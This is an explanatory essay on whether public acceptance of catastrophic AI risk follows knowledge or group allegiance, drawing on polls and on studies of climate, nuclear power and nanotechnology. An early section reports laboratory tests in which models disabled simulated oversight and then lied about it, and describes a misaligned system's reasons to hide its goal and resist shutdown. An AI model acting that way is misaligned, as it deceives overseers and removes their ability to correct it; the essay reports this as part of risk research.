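# Does accepting AI risk depend on knowledge or on group allegiance?

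## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

People disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence is, and social scientists have two main explanations for disagreements of this kind. According to the deficit model, people reject what experts say about a risk or a technology because they lack knowledge, so teaching them will resolve the disagreement. According to the theory of identity-protective cognition, people credit or dismiss evidence depending on whether it fits the beliefs that mark membership of their group. Researchers developed both explanations by studying older disputes over nuclear power, climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines.

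Campaigners who warn about AI mostly act on the deficit model. ControlAI, a group that lobbies lawmakers, writes that "the bottleneck right now is lack of awareness". In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI policy advisor García Martínez describes meeting more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 to build "common knowledge" of the danger. If the deficit model is right about AI, these briefings are sensible and there should be more of them. If acceptance depends mostly on group allegiance, the same briefings could leave an audience as divided as before, and who gives them might matter more than what they contain.

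### What there is to accept

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human control. Job losses and misinformation are separate matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path back. The fear arises because developers train these systems and cannot fully predict the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. This is harmless in a game, but a much more capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to hide this and resist shutdown, because it could not achieve its goal if switched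 off. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. To cause a catastrophe, such a system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. The evidence so far concerns the separate capabilities and does not show that current systems could cause full loss of control.

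"Accepting" this risk can mean thinking serious harm from AI is likely, worrying about it, ranking it high among problems, or supporting policies against it. In American polls from 2026, the level of acceptance varied widely depending on which of these was measured. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. About 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% favored independent safety standards for AI companies.

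The proportion of Americans who accept AI risk is 6%, 27%, 73% or 86%, depending on what "accept" means. The two polls differ in date and wording, and not everybody in the 86% has extinction in mind. Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at Quinnipiac, pointed out that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. But the 27% and the 6% come from the same sample of voters, a quarter of whom thought extinction possible and did not rank AI as an important issue.

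Climate researchers have already faced this problem. In *Determinants and Measurement of Climate Change Risk Perception, Worry, and Concern*, van der Linden (2017) asks how far the choice of measure influences the result. In *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2020) review work in which personal worry was more closely associated with support for climate policy than less emotional judgments were. A lesson about AI could therefore raise someone's estimate of the danger without changing how they vote, and a study that measured only the estimate would report a success.

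### Ignorance or allegiance

The deficit model had critics early. In *Public understanding of science*, Ziman (1991) described a "simple 'deficit' model" that attributes everything to public ignorance, and judged that it could not adequately explain many of the results of the research program the article reports. Simis (2016) criticized the model for assuming that every member of the public interprets a given fact in the same way. In *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), the National Academies, the main American scientific advisory body, called the model "wrong" because people may already understand what scientists know and still, for other reasons, disagree or act differently.

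The National Academies rejected only the idea that missing knowledge *fully* explains why people do not accept scientific claims. The claim worth testing on AI is the weaker one, that knowledge explains part of it. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, found that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes toward science.

Identity-protective cognition is a kind of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Here the motive is to stay in good standing with one's own group. The best-known proponent of this explanation is Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City. If the worker voices anxiety about climate change, colleagues may shun them. If the worker is wrong about climate change,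 nothing happens, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate. The individual therefore benefits from believing what the group believes, even though everyone is worse off when everyone reasons this way.

The most distinctive claim of the group-allegiance theory is that education should make people better at defending their side. People can find out what their group thinks without scientific training, but explaining away awkward evidence takes skill, and people who know more science have more of it.

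Kahan, Dawson and colleagues say in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that the conditions for this kind of reasoning are rare. Americans do not divide into camps over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, or over the health risk of cell phone radiation. Until a factual question becomes a badge of group membership, the theory predicts that people who know more will interpret the evidence better. An absence of party differences over AI would therefore be consistent with the theory, and would mean only that AI had not yet become such a badge.

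### An equation for both

A single equation can hold both explanations. Let K be a person's knowledge, from −1 for the least informed to +1 for the best informed, and let G be the person's group, either −1 or +1. The group may be a political party. It may also be a cultural worldview, which is a person's position on two scales, hierarchy against equality and individualism against community, that Kahan and others use to predict which risks the person fears. Then:

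concern = a + b·K + c·G + d·K·G

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the part of knowledge's effect that both groups share, and *c* is the effect of belonging to a group. The last term is an interaction effect, where *d* measures how much the effect of knowledge depends on the group. Each unit of knowledge changes concern by b + d in one group and b − d in the other. The gap in concern between the groups is 2c + 2d·K.

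The numbers in the following table are invented. Concern runs from 0 to 10, and the two groups are equal in size.

| Invented case | Concern | Least informed (G = −1, G = +1) | Best informed (G = −1, G = +1) | Gap, least to best informed | Average, least to best informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit model | 5 + K | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 0 to 0 | 4 to 6 |
| Identity account | 5 + G + K·G | 5, 5 | 3, 7 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 5 |
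| Knowledge and group both count, separately | 5 + K + G | 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 2 to 2 | 4 to 6 |
| Knowledge dissolves the division | 5 + K + G − K·G | 2, 6 | 6, 6 | 4 to 0 | 4 to 6 |

In the deficit row, everyone who learns more worries more, regardless of group. In the identity row, the least informed members of both groups are at 5, while the best informed are at 3 in one group and 7 in the other, so the overall average stays at 5.

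If a survey finds no relation between knowledge and concern, knowledge may have no effect on anyone. It could just as well raise concern by two points in half the population and lower it by two points in the other half. The average effect is zero in both cases, so researchers need to split the sample by group before the survey can support either explanation.

A rising average is not much better, because three of the four rows show the same rise, from 4 to 6, and describe very different publics. Unequal group sizes can also produce a rise by themselves. If 70% of people in the identity row belong to the group with G = +1, the average climbs from 5 among the least informed to 5.8 among the best informed. This seems to support the deficit model modestly, although knowledge is making the other 30% less concerned.

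The last row shows what a defender of the deficit model should predict when groups already disagree. If people copy their group only because they cannot judge the evidence, those who can judge it should copy less, and the gap should shrink. The sign of *d* is therefore the key test, because a gap that narrows with knowledge favors the deficit model and one that widens favors the identity account.

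Real data are messier. Gregersen and colleagues used interviews with 44,387 people in Israel and 22 European countries from 2016 and 2017, with worry about climate change on a scale from 1 to 5. People who expected bad effects from climate change worried more than people who did not, across the political spectrum. By the study's coefficients, though, the difference was almost half a point at the far left and under a fifth of a point at the far right. Both *b* and the interaction are at work there, and neither pure account fits. (K in this case was what people believed about the climate, which is not quite the same as what they knew.)

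A study's result can depend on how it measures K. Objective knowledge is what a person gets right on a test, and subjective knowledge is how much they say they know. Gregersen and colleagues point out that several of the climate studies that found education or understanding had different effects on the left and the right used years of schooling or people's own ratings of their understanding. People with strong opinions may well claim a strong understanding, so a left-right gap that widens with claimed knowledge could simply be widening with strength of opinion.

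### Other reasons to worry or not

If the gap between two groups widens with tested knowledge, people may be protecting an identity, but the gap could also come from differences in whom they trust. If the groups rely on different newspapers and different experts, the members who read most will end up furthest apart, though they may all be reasoning honestly from the sources they trust. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by presenting the same message from different sources.

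Differences in values could also explain the disagreement. Two people can agree about what AI will probably do and differ over how much it matters. Gregersen and colleagues suggest that left and right differ in this way about the climate. If so, groups would differ in worry or policy support but little or not at all in how likely they think the outcomes are, which is another reason to distinguish the four senses. Material interest should follow occupation more than party, because a worker at an AI company and an illustrator losing commissions to AI have different stakes whatever their politics.

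Direct experience is another possible explanation. In a live conversation about The Argument's poll, Lakshya Jain, who directs political data there, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, with exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. If concern depends on experience, it should jump after an event that brings the danger into voters' lives, among the informed and the uninformed alike.

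A survey taken at one moment can rarely separate these explanations. Experiments do better because researchers can change one thing at a time. They randomly assign some people to get facts about AI and others to get a party cue, which is information about where a party or its leaders stand. Polls repeated over years also help, because researchers can see whether the partisan gap (the difference in percentage points between supporters of two parties giving the same answer) opens before or after politicians take sides.

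### Where AI differs from the older cases

Scientists first used the deficit model to explain why the public distrusted technologies that experts considered safe. They blamed ignorance, and Simis repeats an old slogan for this view, "To know science is to love it". People who warn about AI use the model to explain why the public fears too little. Others had already used it this way for climate change. The version that Kahan and colleagues tested in 2012 blamed public apathy on poor understanding. With AI, however, knowledge could raise or lower fear, depending on what a person learns. Someone might be reassured by learning how a language model works, then frightened by learning the argument about wrong goals and shutdown. Researchers can't predict the sign of *b* until they specify what K is knowledge of.

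A test of knowledge also needs agreed answers. Scientists agree on the causes of climate change, but experts don't agree on the size of catastrophic AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think extinction is plausible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports individual estimates from effectively zero to 99%. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the odds of AI killing humanity within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An examiner therefore can't mark "AI will probably kill everyone" right or wrong, but can assess whether a person is able to state the argument, name its premises and say which parts the objections weaken.

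Campaigners do not always distinguish understanding from agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, wrote that policymakers will pass strong enough laws "if and only if they come to understand this central truth", namely that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone. By that standard, a legislator who follows every step of the argument but rejects one premise has failed to understand it, and no evidence could count against the deficit model.

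People can be well informed about AI risk and still disagree about it. The first commenter under MIRI's post puts the chance of extinction this century below 20%, and says several people at MIRI put it at 80% or more. The commenter lays out MIRI's argument in four steps, while admitting that MIRI would object to the details, and complains that it yields no predictions that anyone could check beforehand. The commenter may be wrong, but is well informed. So are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they examine accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and conclude that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if their view of AI is correct.

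People also agree with views they don't understand. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. The two warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers nudged toward their view by the disappointment might not have understood it. A survey that counted agreement with that view as understanding would have ranked those readers among the best informed.

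## 1985 to 2008: the belief that knowledge brings acceptance

The deficit model entered British science policy in 1985, before anyone had tested it much. That year a working group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote *The Public Understanding of Science*, known as the Bodmer report, for the Royal Society. The group argued that better public understanding of science would make Britain more prosperous, improve public and private decisions and enrich people's lives. Miller, Bauer and colleagues, in *"The Public Understanding of Science" – a generation on*, recall that British scientists felt under attack in the Thatcher years, and that the Royal Society thought it had to address public ignorance and indifference.

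On risk, the group came close to the pure deficit model. Some people seemed to want nuclear power plants with no risk, and the group attributed much of this to ignorance of how risks compare and a mistaken belief that science can deliver absolute safety. But it allowed for other reasons, such as beliefs about the power of large organizations, and wrote that wider understanding of an issue "will not automatically lead to a consensus about the best answer". The physicist John Ziman, whose criticism of the deficit model appeared six years later, was a member of the group.

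The Royal Society group had little evidence to go on, because pollsters had mostly asked what people thought of science and rarely what they knew. Some of the best figures came from a 1982 American survey, in which 90% of the people most interested in and knowledgeable about science thought its benefits had outweighed its harms, against 66% of the least attentive three-fifths. But the surveyors had sorted people by interest and knowledge together, so the gap may exist only because people who like science follow it. The group asked for research on how to measure understanding.

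### Quizzing the public

In 1988 Jon Miller in the United States and John Durant's team in Britain developed a quiz of factual questions, later called the Oxford scale, and researchers have used versions of it in many surveys since. People answer "true", "false" or "don't know" to statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made" or "lasers work by focusing sound waves" (both false). The 1988 British survey, which Jane Gregory describes in an account of the period, also asked about the processes of science.

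*The public understanding of science* (Durant, Evans and Thomas, 1989) reported that people in Britain and the United States said they were more interested in science than in sport, but that their knowledge was less impressive than their interest. One survey item, "Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria", became notorious. In Northern Ireland in 1998, 44% of people correctly said it was false, 39% said it was true and 17% did not know, according to the survey archive ARK. Catholics and Protestants did about equally badly, with 40% of each giving the wrong answer. Beliefs about antibiotics had not become a sign of group allegiance, even in a society divided by religion on many other matters.

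A science writer, in the Geological Society's *Delicate exotic fruity*, called the 1989 questionnaire a "frankly ludicrous pub-quiz" and thought many biologists would struggle with the antibiotics question. The complaint has some force if the quiz is meant to show whether people know what they need to know. Survey researchers use it more modestly, to rank people roughly by knowledge, which is all a test of the deficit model requires. The National Academies' *Science Literacy* (2016) compares it to a graduate admissions test, where nobody needs the particular answers later but people who get them right tend to know other things too.

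The first serious test in Britain partly supported the model. Evans and Durant (1995), in *The relationship between knowledge and attitudes in the public understanding of science in Britain*, analyzed a national sample of more than 2,000 people. Those who knew more were slightly more favorable than others to science in general, but less supportive of morally contentious research, such as work on human embryos. It's hard to attribute their opposition to a failure of understanding, because someone can understand exactly what a scientist does with an embryo and think it wrong, and may have started to object only after learning what the research involves.

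Evans and Durant also found that better-informed people gave more consistent answers, which tended to come closer to a position for or against. A 1992 British study of agricultural biotechnology similarly found that high knowledge was associated with both very positive and very negative views. Knowledge may therefore make opinions firmer without affecting whether they are positive or negative, and an average across the whole sample would not show this.

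### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The best-known objection to the deficit model came from Wynne's interviews with hill farmers in the Lake District, in northern England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident (*Misunderstood misunderstanding*, 1992). In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive cesium onto the farmers' pastures. Government scientists at first said the effects would be negligible. On June 20 the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists said the ban would last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. In Cumbria it initially covered about 500 farms. Within three months that number had fallen to 150, and those farms were still under restriction when Wynne wrote.

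The scientists' predictions were wrong because they came from studies of alkaline clay, which binds cesium so that plants cannot take it up. The soil of the Cumbrian hills is acid peat, in which cesium stays mobile, passes into the grass, and gets back into the lambs. This became known only after about two years. Meanwhile, scientists advised farmers to keep their lambs until cesium levels fell, and farmers who did so ran short of grass and could lose their compensation.

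The farmers also knew things that the scientists did not ask about. In one trial, researchers spread a mineral called bentonite on hillside plots to see whether it would bind the cesium, and fenced sheep in on each plot. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. When an official suggested feeding the sheep straw, one farmer told the interviewers he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at it.

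A more serious dispute was about where the cesium came from. The contaminated area lay next to Sellafield, a nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and many farmers suspected that the plant was responsible. Scientists replied that the samples matched Chernobyl in their ratio of two forms of cesium, one of which decays much faster than the other. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had about two parts of the slow form to one of the fast, while older material from Sellafield had about ten to one. When the interviewers asked farmers why they didn't believe this, many started talking about the 1957 fire and the secrecy around it. The interviewers did not see at first that the farmers were answering the question by saying that the same sort of people had misled them before. Officials later conceded that only about half the cesium came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources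 including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

The deficit model does badly at explaining why the farmers rejected official advice. They knew more than the experts on some points, and on others they judged the experts by their poor record. This looks more like reasonable distrust than like identity-protective cognition, the rival explanation that people believe what their group believes. Wynne does put social identity at the center, but he means the identity of skilled hill farmers whom outsiders treated as ignorant. The farmers' other loyalties gave them reasons not to suspect Sellafield. Many had relatives and neighbors who worked there, and a long-standing blight from the plant would have hurt lamb sales. These ties kept farmers from voicing their suspicions to the media, but the farmers still had them.

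Some readers thought that Wynne had drawn too much from the case. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, questioned whether the idea of defending social identities added much to a story of bad advice. Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, re-examined the case as a problem about expertise, and argued that their approach sometimes calls for more public involvement in technical decisions and sometimes for less. The farmers were experts on sheep, but most people have no comparable expertise to set against what scientists tell them about a new technology. In-depth interviews in one district can show that this kind of distrust exists, but not how common it is.

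### A reply from the survey researchers

By the 1990s the field had split by method. Survey researchers had a reputation for believing in the deficit model, and its critics mostly did interviews and case studies. *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research* (Bauer, Allum and Miller, 2007) accepts the criticism of the deficit model but objects to treating it as a criticism of surveys.

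Sturgis and Allum had already tried to test both sides with one dataset, the 1996 British Social Attitudes Survey. The critics held that what matters is whether people understand how politics, money and regulation shape science, so Sturgis and Allum used political knowledge as a proxy for that understanding. Scientific knowledge still predicted attitudes to science, but the size of its effect depended on how much people knew about politics, so both sides could find some support in the result. However, political knowledge is a poor substitute for what the Cumbrian farmers had learned from living next to Sellafield for thirty years.

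Trust itself is easier to measure in a survey, and when researchers have measured it, it has often predicted acceptance better than knowledge has. The National Academies describe a 2001 American study in which knowledge of genetics had a moderate positive effect on support for biotechnology and trust in the relevant institutions had a much stronger one.

### How large is the effect?

In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Allum, Sturgis and colleagues tried to settle how strongly knowledge and attitudes go together. They collected 193 national surveys from 40 countries, most from between 1989 and 2004. Because published results tend to leave out null findings, they went back to the raw data and ran the same analysis on every survey, holding age, sex and education constant. Many surveys asked about several technologies, so this produced 499 estimates.

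The average was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that number gives the share of the differences in people's attitudes that go along with differences in their knowledge, which is about 0.6%. This share is approximate because, with the controls, 0.08 is strictly a regression coefficient and not a correlation. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 53% of the more knowledgeable half of people would be more favorable than the typical person, compared with 50% if knowledge and attitudes were unrelated.

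The overall relation is tiny but robust, or "shallow but broad", as Allum and colleagues called it. When they added 200 imaginary estimates of exactly zero, in case they had missed some surveys, the average fell only to 0.05. The relation did not change with the year of the survey, and differences between countries explained only about a tenth of the variation in the estimates. The United States alone clearly stood out, with knowledge and attitudes more closely related there than the team's model predicted.

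The average also combines quite different pairings of a quiz with an attitude. The following estimates for each pairing come from adding up the coefficients in the team's model.

| Attitude toward | General science quiz | Biology and genetics quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no data |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
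| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The figures for nuclear power and genetic medicine in the middle column are not statistically distinguishable from the 0.14 for science in general. The figures for modified food and environmental science are clearly lower. General knowledge had almost nothing to do with views of modified food, while knowledge of genetics had a little. (The National Academies describe that second relation as potentially negative, but the coefficients add up to a positive number.)

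The survey questions help explain the negative figure for environmental science. One item asked whether science will deal with environmental damage "with little change to our way of life", and a well-informed person might well say no. It is reasonable to score that answer as a less favorable attitude to science, but the answer doesn't show that the person misunderstands what experts think.

The correlation of 0.08 may be too low. Short quizzes measure knowledge badly, which pulls any correlation toward zero. Holding education constant also removes some of the effect of knowledge, because many people gained their knowledge at school. But even if the true correlation for science in general were 0.28, twice the measured figure, knowledge would account for only about 8% of the differences in attitude.

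The analysis had no measure of party or worldview, which is a more important gap for the dispute between knowledge and group allegiance. Allum and colleagues therefore could not estimate *d* in the previous section's equation, and their small average may hide opposite effects in different groups.

### Newer figures

*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to an update. It used a single 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries, most of which the earlier work had not covered. With controls, the relation between knowledge and a favorable view of science was 0.158, close to the 0.14 from 2008. This suggests that knowledge accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in attitudes. People who knew more tended to be more positive in every country except Morocco.

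The consistency is impressive, but the test of knowledge was weak. Its three questions asked whether studying diseases is part of science, whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine, and how well they had understood a definition of science that the interviewer had just read out. The last is a self-rating, so the scale mixes objective with subjective knowledge. The attitude questions asked whether science benefits people and will improve life for the next generation, and none was about a disputed technology. Sturgis and colleagues also say that they cannot tell cause from effect, because people who already like science may learn more about it.

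Studies of teaching come closer than surveys to showing cause. Chen (2026) pooled studies of science education about climate change and found that the lessons improved attitudes by 0.88 standard deviations on average, a far larger effect than anything in the surveys. This estimate does not replace the 2008 figure, because it measures what happens after a lesson, not how knowledge and attitudes are related in a population. It is also very uncertain, resting on 11 results with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.60. Only three results concerned what people later did about the climate, and the effect on those actions was not statistically significant.

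## 2005 to 2017: climate change and reasoning in defence of one's group

From the mid-2000s, Dan Kahan and collaborators built the measure of worldview that Allum and colleagues' analysis lacked. They based it on the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in *Risk and Culture* (1982). According to this theory, people tend to fear the dangers that fit their idea of how society should be organized.

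If everybody agreed that industrial pollution was very dangerous, governments would restrict industry. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect authority and want to leave enterprise alone, would dislike that, so they tend to doubt the danger. "Egalitarian communitarians" blame industry for inequality and already think it deserves restricting, so they find the danger easy to believe. The theory predicts that other risks will divide people differently, with hierarchical communitarians seeing abortion as risky and compulsory psychiatric treatment as safe, and egalitarian individualists seeing the reverse.

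Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) placed people on the two scales by asking how far they agreed with twelve statements. One statement on the individualism scale was "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives", and one on the hierarchy scale was "Society as a whole has become too soft and feminine". These are themselves political opinions, and someone who thinks the government interferes too much will probably not want it to regulate emissions. A strong relation between the scales and worry about the climate is therefore less surprising than the word "worldview" suggests. But the scales do not simply duplicate party. In the 2012 study, the average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican and the average egalitarian communitarian was an independent who leaned Democratic, yet they differed more over the climate than their politics alone would predict.

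### A technology few people knew

Few Americans in the 2000s claimed to know much about nanotechnology, which works with particles about the size of atoms. Those who did were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some commentators inferred that support would grow as more people learned about it. This "familiarity hypothesis" applied the deficit model to a new technology. It relied on subjective knowledge, since pollsters had only asked people how much they thought they knew.

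*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2009) tested the hypothesis on 1,862 Americans, most of them unfamiliar with nanotechnology. Some received no information, and others read a balanced account of the risks and benefits. Reading the account did not make people more favorable overall. Compared with people who had read nothing, hierarchical individualists who read it were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, while egalitarian communitarians who read it were more likely to think the opposite. Kahan's explanation for the earlier polls, quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), was that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new technologies first. If so, their enthusiasm led to their familiarity, and teaching everybody else would not make them enthusiasts.

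The participants can hardly have been repeating their group's position, because most of them did not know there was an issue to take a position on. Their values seem to have been enough to divide them. However, whether benefits outweigh risks is partly a question of value, so two readers with the same beliefs about nanoparticles could still answer differently if one cared more about new products and the other about who gets hurt. The experiment shows that the same information can lead people to opposite conclusions, but it does not show that anyone misread the information to stay in good standing with a group.

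John Gastil, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the Nanotechnology Project that it was fair to expect that attitudes toward nanotechnology might divide as it became better known, as they had over nuclear power and climate change.

### The climate survey

Climate change already divided Americans when Kahan's team surveyed 1,540 adults in January 2010. Respondents rated the risk climate change poses to "human health, safety, or prosperity" from 0 to 10. They also answered 22 questions, eight from the standard science quiz and fourteen testing numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. In one numeracy question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and respondents had to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, which 12% of people gave, though ten cents is the tempting answer.

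People who scored higher worried very slightly less, whereas under the deficit model they should have worried more. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for the science quiz and −0.09 for numeracy. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Do people with higher levels of "science aptitude" see more risk*, Kahan reports that less concerned people answered an average of 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly and more concerned people 12.3. Worldview mattered far more. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians at 7.4.

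Although the overall correlation was near zero, concern rose with test scores among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The table below converts the study's coefficients into points on the 0 to 10 scale, for people one standard deviation below and above the average test score. It includes nuclear power, which the team asked about in the same way. The worldview figures are for people one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales. I calculated the gaps before rounding.

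| Risk | Group | Low test score | High test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Hierarchical individualists | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Climate change | Egalitarian communitarians | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Climate change | Gap | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear power | Hierarchical individualists | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Nuclear power | Egalitarian communitarians | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Nuclear power | Gap | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The climate gap widened by about one point as test scores rose, which counts against the deficit model. But the gap was already nearly five points among people with low scores, so most of the division did not depend on skill or knowledge. In the first section's equation, *c* is about ten times as large as *d*. With the interaction added, the model explained 31% of the variation in concern, up from 30%. An effect this small could easily fail to appear in another sample, so later researchers had good reason to retest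 it.

The results for nuclear power are much less well known and fit the deficit model better. In both groups, people with higher scores worried less, as scientists who blamed the fear of nuclear power on ignorance would have expected. Test scores alone explained 9% of the variation in concern, compared with under 1% for climate change. But the gap between the groups still widened as scores rose, because concern fell faster among hierarchical individualists. Neither an account based only on knowledge nor one based only on group allegiance predicts this combination.

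### Why agreeing with one's friends can be rational

Kahan's team did not conclude that people were reasoning badly. The 2012 paper pairs the refinery worker in Oklahoma City, whose colleagues might shun anyone anxious about the climate, with an English professor in Boston who tells colleagues that the scientific consensus is a "hoax". Both would suffer for their opinions, which would have no effect on the climate.

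The argument can be written as a calculation. Suppose a person's opinion has a probability *p* of changing climate policy, the change would spare them harm worth *B*, and holding the opinion would lose them friendships, respect and perhaps work worth *S*. Siding with the evidence against the group benefits them only if *p* × *B* is greater than *S*. For an ordinary voter *p* is practically zero, so even a very large *B* cannot make up for a modest *S*. Kahan's team thinks people learn, without noticing, to credit the information that keeps them on good terms with those they depend on.

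The calculation counts only harm to the person holding the opinion. Somebody who also cares about strangers should multiply *B* by a very large number, and then *p* × *B* may not be small. The survey also did not measure *S*, since it did not ask whether anyone had lost a friend over climate change. Kahan, Peters and colleagues offered the argument as their "best provisional understanding" and said that it needed experimental testing.

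It also applies less well to people with power. A legislator's opinion has a real chance of changing policy, so the argument does not carry over directly to the parliamentarians whom campaigners brief about AI. (A legislator who breaks with the party may also pay a much larger *S*.)

If the argument is right, explaining the science more clearly will not end the conflict. Kahan said in *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012) that information could help, as long as no group felt that accepting it was "akin to betrayal of their cultural group". The 2012 paper recommends using speakers from different cultural communities and presenting policies in ways that appeal to people with different values.

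### Skin cream and guns

The climate survey recorded opinions, so it could not show anyone bending the evidence. In the spring of 2013 Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tried to observe this directly, in an experiment with 1,111 American adults. Some of them read about an invented trial of a new cream for skin rashes and saw the results in a table. Big Think's *The Smarter We Are, the Dumber About the Facts We Can Be* reproduces the counts:

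| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. *When Numbers Get Politicized*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, explains that the right method is to compare rates. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 (84%) who did not use it, so patients did better without the cream. Two tempting shortcuts lead to the opposite conclusion. Comparing the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse leaves out the patients who did not use the cream. Comparing the 223 with the 107 non-users who got better overlooks that many more patients used the cream than went without it.

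Kahan's team had chosen the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. In another version they swapped the column headings, so that the same numbers showed the cream working. Two further versions used the same numbers to compare cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns counted cities where crime had fallen or risen. In one version the ban was associated with less crime, and in the other with more. Each participant saw only one of the four versions. Overall, 59% chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

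The most numerate tenth of participants got at least seven of nine numeracy questions right. Although both tables required the same arithmetic, 75% of this group read the skin-cream table correctly and only 57% read the gun table correctly.

Politics explains much of the difference. In the version where the ban reduced crime, the shortcuts suggest that it increased crime. A conservative Republican may like that answer and stop there. A liberal Democrat has a reason to look again, and one who is good with numbers will find the mistake. When the headings are swapped, the liberal Democrat may stop at the wrong answer and the conservative Republican has a reason to look again. The next table gives the team's estimates of how much the chance of a correct answer rose between people who got three numeracy questions right and people who got seven.

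| | Correct answer suited their side | Correct answer went against their side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points | 3 points |

Neither figure in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer was one they would like, so the two sides were further apart among the more numerate. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data favored their side than when it went against it, compared with 45 points for the more numerate. The skin-cream versions showed no meaningful difference between the parties.

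This experiment is better evidence for identity-protective cognition than the climate survey, because the question had a right answer and the team assigned its versions at random. But the result is not very precise. The increase from 25 to 45 points has a margin of error of 16 points, and the most numerate tenth included only about 110 people, spread over four versions.

The team also found, unexpectedly, that people with average politics and average numeracy were about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed the ban increasing crime than when it showed the ban reducing crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views expected such a ban to fail. If so, people may check a result harder when it surprises them, whether or not their group cares about it. Liberals and conservatives expect different things from gun laws, so this habit alone could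 make their answers differ. The team measured participants' politics but not their prior beliefs about gun bans, so it could not separate the effect of group loyalty from that of ordinary surprise. Later researchers took up this problem.

### What a survey question measures

Polls regularly find that about 45% of Americans reject human evolution. Kahan (2015), in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, argued that commentators who regularly blame science teaching for this were misreading the polls. He drew on a 2014 survey in which 2,000 adults took an 18-question test of science knowledge and reasoning. Among people with average scores, about 80% of the less religious agreed that humans developed from earlier species, compared with only about 30% of the more religious. Religious people with higher scores were no more likely to agree, and if anything were slightly less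 likely.

The difference disappeared when the statement began "According to the theory of evolution". Religious people knew the theory but had declined to say that they believed it. Several studies that Kahan cites also found that people who say they believe in evolution understand natural selection no better than people who say they don't.

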